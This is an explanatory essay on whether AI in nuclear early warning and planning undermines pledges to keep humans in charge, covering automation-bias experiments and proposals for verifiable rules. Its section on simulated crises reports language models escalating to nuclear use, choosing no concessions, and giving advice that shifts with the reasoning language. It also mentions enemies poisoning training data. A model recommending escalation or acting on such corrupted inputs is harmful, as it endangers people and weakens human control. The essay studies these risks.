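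By 28 November, neither the United States nor China had explained how their agreement on military AI would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

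## AI in warning, planning and advice: what the pledges leave open

A leader can keep the final decision on nuclear use and still have very little to base it on. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) describes a chain of command in which software processes the data from satellites and radars and sends the leader a confident recommendation, with nobody else involved. Lin, who studies security and technology at Stanford, thinks this would technically meet a promise to keep a human in the loop, because the leader still decides. But the leader would know nothing about the attack except what the system reported, and so could not tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

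The sentence from Lima allows this arrangement. A government might claim that even the broader promises of 2022 allow it, if one officer looked at the recommendation before it reached the leader. Whether the leader's decision still protects against a mistaken war depends on what the software does beforehand and whether anyone can check it.

### What the armed forces have disclosed

Nuclear forces have used automation since the Cold War. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, distinguishes older programs, which follow rules that people wrote, from machine learning, in which programs find patterns in many examples. The older programs helped with logistics, missile guidance and early warning, but were unreliable in situations their rules did not cover. A modern model can handle more varied data, but it stores what it has learned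 in up to trillions of numbers, so it is hard to tell why it gave a particular answer.

The United States has published more than China or India about AI in nuclear forces. According to Kimball, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that advanced AI provides "decision advantage" and could help integrate conventional and nuclear capabilities. Saltini reports that Cotton also wanted AI to automate data processing and speed up sharing with allies, while keeping a human in the loop. In March 2025 he told a Senate subcommittee that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making". A year later his successor, Richard Correll, told the House that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and help interpret "vast data streams".

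Correll's sentence leaves open whether those streams include warnings of missile attack. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal procedures for nuclear decisions. He thought it almost certain that states would use AI in neighbouring systems, such as those for intelligence. Correll and Shanahan could both be right if Strategic Command uses AI mainly to analyse intelligence and make plans.

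China's use of AI is harder to establish. Saalman relies largely on technical journals, news stories and industry reports, which suggest that China uses AI in radars and other early-warning systems. She expects AI to help China's missile force sift its data faster, but Chinese officials have not published details that would confirm this.

Russia has disclosed little about its use of AI in nuclear command and control. Saltini reports a consensus among Russian experts that human judgement should and will remain central to decisions on nuclear use, but this does not establish what software Russian command posts use. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to integrate AI into nuclear command and control. He may be right, but the public evidence is much better for the United States than for China or Russia.

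### How an error becomes an agreed picture

Suppose a country has put three AI programs between its sensors and its leader. One night, sunlight reflects off high clouds, as it did in 1983, and a satellite records five bright spots over an enemy's missile fields.

The warning program compares the spots with the rocket launches in its training data and labels them as missiles, with 97% confidence. That figure measures how closely the spots resemble those launches, not the probability of an attack. It means very little if the training data included no clouds like these.

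A fusion program then combines the satellite report with other evidence. The radars have detected nothing, but real missiles would still be below the horizon, so the program rightly gives this little weight. It also processes an intelligence summary that mentions unusual activity at the enemy's missile bases. A language model, a program that learns from text and generates it, wrote the summary a minute earlier, basing that claim mainly on the same satellite report. The fusion program therefore counts the evidence from the clouds twice and reports an attack with high confidence.

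Finally, a planning program drafts the options. Its designers set it to rank strikes by how many of the country's own missiles they would save from destruction, so it does not list waiting for the radars as an option. The defence minister, the senior general and the head of the warning centre each tell the leader that an attack is under way, but all three are looking at the same page and relying on the same reflection.

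An officer could still expose the mistake by looking at the raw satellite image, tracing the summary to its source, or insisting on waiting for the radars. But if software gave every command post the same picture, officers would lose a clue that helped them in June 1980, when their displays conflicted.

The summary and the satellite report look like separate evidence but rely on the same data. Two checks can also share a model. If engineers train the satellite and radar programs on the same simulated attacks, both may misread an event that the simulations left out. The checks may also share a route, as the American displays did in June 1980. A shared route has failed before, but the danger of shared models is so far mostly inferred. Even occasional shared failures can make a second sensor's confirmation nearly worthless, as in the earlier example with made-up numbers.

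Lin argues that an AI that combined all the warning data in November 1979 would almost certainly have mistaken the simulated attack for a real one, because a realistic exercise includes all the sensor data of a real attack. But this depends on where the simulation entered the system. An AI that received its data from the computer running the simulation would have made that mistake, while one with its own connection to the sensors would have found, as the officers did, that no sensor had detected a launch. A second check, human or machine, therefore needs a connection to the sensors that does not pass through the system it is checking.

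Errors can also come from outside the nuclear system. Shanahan warns that leaders may not know AI has shaped their understanding of a crisis. For example, an image-recognition program built for conventional war might mistake fuel trucks for mobile missile launchers, and an analyst might put the result in a report that nuclear planners later use. An enemy could also corrupt training data or send faked recordings of commanders. None of this would clearly break a pledge about nuclear command, because the program at fault would belong to another part of the armed forces.

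### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Automation bias can make a human check much weaker than it looks. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment measuring how far people rely on AI in a military task. The researchers gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to judge whether a partly hidden plane belonged to their own side or an enemy. In most rounds, participants then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the suggestion was right.

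People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with a suggestion. When the suggestion came from the AI, the chance of changing was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. A little familiarity with AI seems to have made people rely on it more. But these figures measure reliance, not error, because it is sensible to change a wrong answer after good advice.

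*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses the same test to compare 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young members of the public who had attended university. The cadets changed their answers about 60% as often as the public did, though the paper gives two sets of figures: 14% and 23% in its summary statistics, and 6.5% and 11.6% in its discussion. In the easier rounds, members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias, and suggest that military education may help.

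The cadets were also much better at the task, identifying 77% of the planes correctly in practice, against 52% for the public. People who are good at a task have less reason to change their answers. The public also took the test three years before the cadets did. So the difference does not show that training in AI protects officers.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly undergone "extensive testing and training" as when it was still in testing. That was reasonable, because they could not know that the better-tested adviser was no more likely to be right. But officers may also give a warning system that has passed years of tests more trust than it deserves in a situation the tests did not cover. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more errors of this sort with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation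 whose accuracy varied. If this holds for warning systems, one that has worked for ten years could be especially hard to doubt when it fails.

People also sometimes reject correct output from automated systems. In 1988 the combat system of the American cruiser USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew rejected its output under stress and shot the airliner down. In 2003, by contrast, errors in the automated systems of American Patriot air defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people.

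A leader would be in a different position from the people in these experiments. The cadets could compare a wing or tail with a picture in the guide, whereas a president would probably see only a summary. The president would also have minutes instead of seconds, and advisers who could object. The stakes might make a leader more sceptical of the machine or more afraid to ignore it. The experiments show that people who have something to check do not always check it well, but they do not measure how often a president would accept a false warning.

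### Language models in simulated crises

Since 2024, researchers have also tested what language models do when they play leaders or advise them. In wargames between invented countries, Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that most models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a US–China wargame without nuclear options and found that the models could be more aggressive.

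In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a rule that simulated accidents replaced its choice with a more extreme one. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, even the minor ones.

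Time pressure seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. This is worrying because launch on warning gives a leader very little time to decide. But Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a fictional game. The enemy had no nuclear weapons, and a launch always won the game. When the country was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 12 of 30 runs in English and none of 30 in Japanese. Touchent then told the model which language to reason in.

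| Language of the question | Launch advice when reasoning in English | Launch advice when reasoning in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese | 80% | 7% |

The language of the reasoning mattered more than the language of the question. Telling the model to write its analysis in English also had a large effect in itself, raising the launch rate from 40% to 93%. Language made little difference to five of the other models, which recommended a launch in at least 68% of runs under every condition.

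The largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), is from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI. It tested eight models on 151 scenarios. The researchers turned these into 9,514 questions by changing the country and adding sentences that raised the pressure, and asked each model every question five times. In the 76 crisis scenarios, the models could do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. They chose nuclear use in less than 2% of answers, but nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

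The answers matched across all five runs on only 43% of the crisis questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The share of nuclear answers was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States, a difference that may reflect the countries' different doctrines rather than bias. Gemini gave the most consistent answers but also chose nuclear use most often.

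Nuclear use was common in Payne's games and rare in the answers that Jensen and colleagues collected, probably in large part because the set-ups differed. A long game gives a model many chances to use a weapon, and its rules reward winning. In Touchent's game, a launch carried no risk. These rates don't predict how often a model would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis.

The studies are better evidence that AI advice can change for reasons unrelated to the enemy's behaviour, such as the language of the analysis or a second run of the same question. A real official who read only one answer would not know that the next run might have given a different one. It would be safer to run the question several times and show the official how much the answers differ.

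Simulated games leave out much of what happens around a leader. Staff could reject a model's suggestion, and a military version with its own documents and instructions might behave differently from the public one. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models refused direct questions about nuclear use, but a model might treat a real crisis differently. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so their study cannot show whether experts would have been more consistent. They recommend studying people and models together, which would be the only way to find out whether a leader follows a model's advice.

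### The case for AI in warning

People who favour AI in warning can fairly say that the present system also makes mistakes. Su and colleagues accept that AI might give leaders more time to think by identifying launches sooner. According to Saltini, it could also help to vet possible launches before anyone alerts the leadership, spot preparations in satellite images and distinguish between types of attack.

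Some Chinese scholars make a similar argument. According to a 2018 report from Tsinghua University, which Saalman summarises, better reconnaissance gives leaders more credible information when countries distrust each other and must guess at each other's intentions. In 2022 an academic at Dalian Maritime University argued that more reliable early warning would reduce misjudgement.

Michael Horowitz raised the lack of real attacks to learn from as an objection to an American "dead hand". This lack is a smaller problem for detecting launches than for judging intent. A program can learn what a launch looks like from satellite launches and missile tests, but it has far less data on what an enemy intends. Lin considers AI better suited to tasks with a clear right answer than to judging intent.

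In the Norwegian rocket alarm of January 1995, software might have worked out sooner that the rocket was heading away from Russia. A very simple program could have checked the alarm against a list of announced launches, if somebody had entered Norway's notice. But Boris Yeltsin could not have learned from any amount of data about rockets whether a hostile country might begin a war with a single missile.

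AI would be safest as an addition to the existing checks. Saltini thinks it is most useful in narrow tasks with backups and human oversight. A state might, for instance, use software to flag possible false alarms but never to confirm an attack. This would reduce mistaken launches, although the software might also flag a real attack as a possible false alarm. Su and colleagues note that the fear of missing an attack can lead states to adopt AI faster and more widely, so some governments would probably reject such a rule.

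The leader may not get the time saved either, because if two rivals both speed up their warning systems, each may plan to launch sooner. Cotton's aim to "accelerate decision-making" could mean giving the president information earlier or expecting an answer earlier. Lin points out that the danger also depends on the weapons. A country without vulnerable missiles in silos would have no need to launch on warning, however good or bad its software was.

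AI can also strengthen human control in tasks that are not time-critical. Lin suggests using it to flag possible problems in the records of people who work with nuclear weapons, which a person would then review, and to recognise authorised staff at site entrances, for example by how they walk.

### Turning the pledges into rules

Most proposals for making the pledges more specific would be hard to verify. Satellites can photograph a missile silo or a submarine under construction, but not a computer program. Lin explains that inspectors inside a command post could not tell what a computer was doing unless they saw the code running on it, and a determined government could disguise the code's purpose. It could also install a different version after they left. Even full access might not be enough, because nobody can read a trained model's numbers and predict what it will do in a rare emergency.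 Governments would also hesitate to grant that access, since anyone who studied their warning software might learn how to fool it.

| Proposal | What it could prevent | What it would miss | Could another state verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No connection between AI warning tools and launch systems | Software launching missiles by itself | A leader ordering a launch after a false warning | Only with very intrusive inspections, and only for the day of the visit |
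| No AI in choosing targets or writing strike options | A leader choosing from a distorted list | A false warning | Hardly, because a list does not show who or what wrote it |
| Fail-safe reviews | Faults that the reviewers test for | Faults that nobody imagined | It might confirm that a review took place, but not how thorough it was |
| Agreed definitions | A government calling a last-minute veto "human control" | Secret violations | A definition only sets the standard for other checks |
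| Regular reports | Misunderstandings about a rival's system | Deliberate lies | Partly, by comparing reports with budgets, contracts and testimony |

Kimball wants AI warning tools to remain physically disconnected from the authority to launch. This would be a sensible precaution and rule out a fully automatic system like the one Lowther and McGiffin proposed. It would not have helped in the example of the sunlit clouds, where the false warning reached the launch system through a leader who believed it.

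Experts disagree about whether AI should help prepare strike options. Kimball would keep it out of all target selection, both in peacetime war plans and in "adaptive" targeting, which means choosing new targets during a war. Lin worries less about peacetime planning, when people have time to examine the results, than about targets chosen in real time. Lin's distinction is easier to defend, but it depends on a thorough peacetime review. A president in a crisis might pick an option from the black book without knowing that software had helped to write it years before. As a partial remedy, Shanahan would require disclosure whenever generative AI, the sort that writes text or makes images, has contributed to an assessment behind a nuclear option.

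A fail-safe review is a government's own examination of its safeguards, and it would benefit that government even if its rivals did nothing. Shanahan calls for detailed studies of how AI in neighbouring systems could influence nuclear decisions, including exercises in which a team tries to make the system fail. Reviewers could also replay the alarms of 1979, 1983 and 1995 through today's software and record what the leader would have seen. They could show officers a mixture of right and wrong warnings and measure how often the officers catch the wrong ones.

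Definitions would give the reviewers a standard. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states jointly identify which features of AI systems they find destabilising. A useful minimum requirement would be that someone with the authority to stop an alarm must see sensor data that has not passed through the AI. This would rule out Lin's fully automated chain, which the phrase "a human in the loop" does not clearly exclude.

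Reports could then cover whether each state meets the standard. In his September article, Kimball added independent audits to the regular reports he had already proposed. Governments would leave out much, but Correll's statement to Congress shows that a commander can say publicly that he uses AI without revealing how the system works. The reports could at least include whether AI is used in missile warning and who can overrule it.

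Lin concludes that states should not rely on international agreements to limit AI in nuclear forces, because nobody could verify them. Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks people often overstate the obstacles to such agreements. It argues that armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement would not go out of date within months. Because much of the technology is commercial, governments could also refer to testing standards that are already partly public. These are good answers to the worry that AI changes too fast for diplomacy, but they do not solve the problem of cheating.

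Whether cheating matters much depends on what the agreement covers. A state might gain a great deal by secretly using AI to find an enemy's submarines, and Lin is mainly concerned with such threats. A state would gain much less by secretly removing the checks on its own warning system, because it could then start a nuclear war by mistake. Agreements on those checks are therefore more likely to last without verification, although a government that feared a surprise attack might still decide that the checks took too long.
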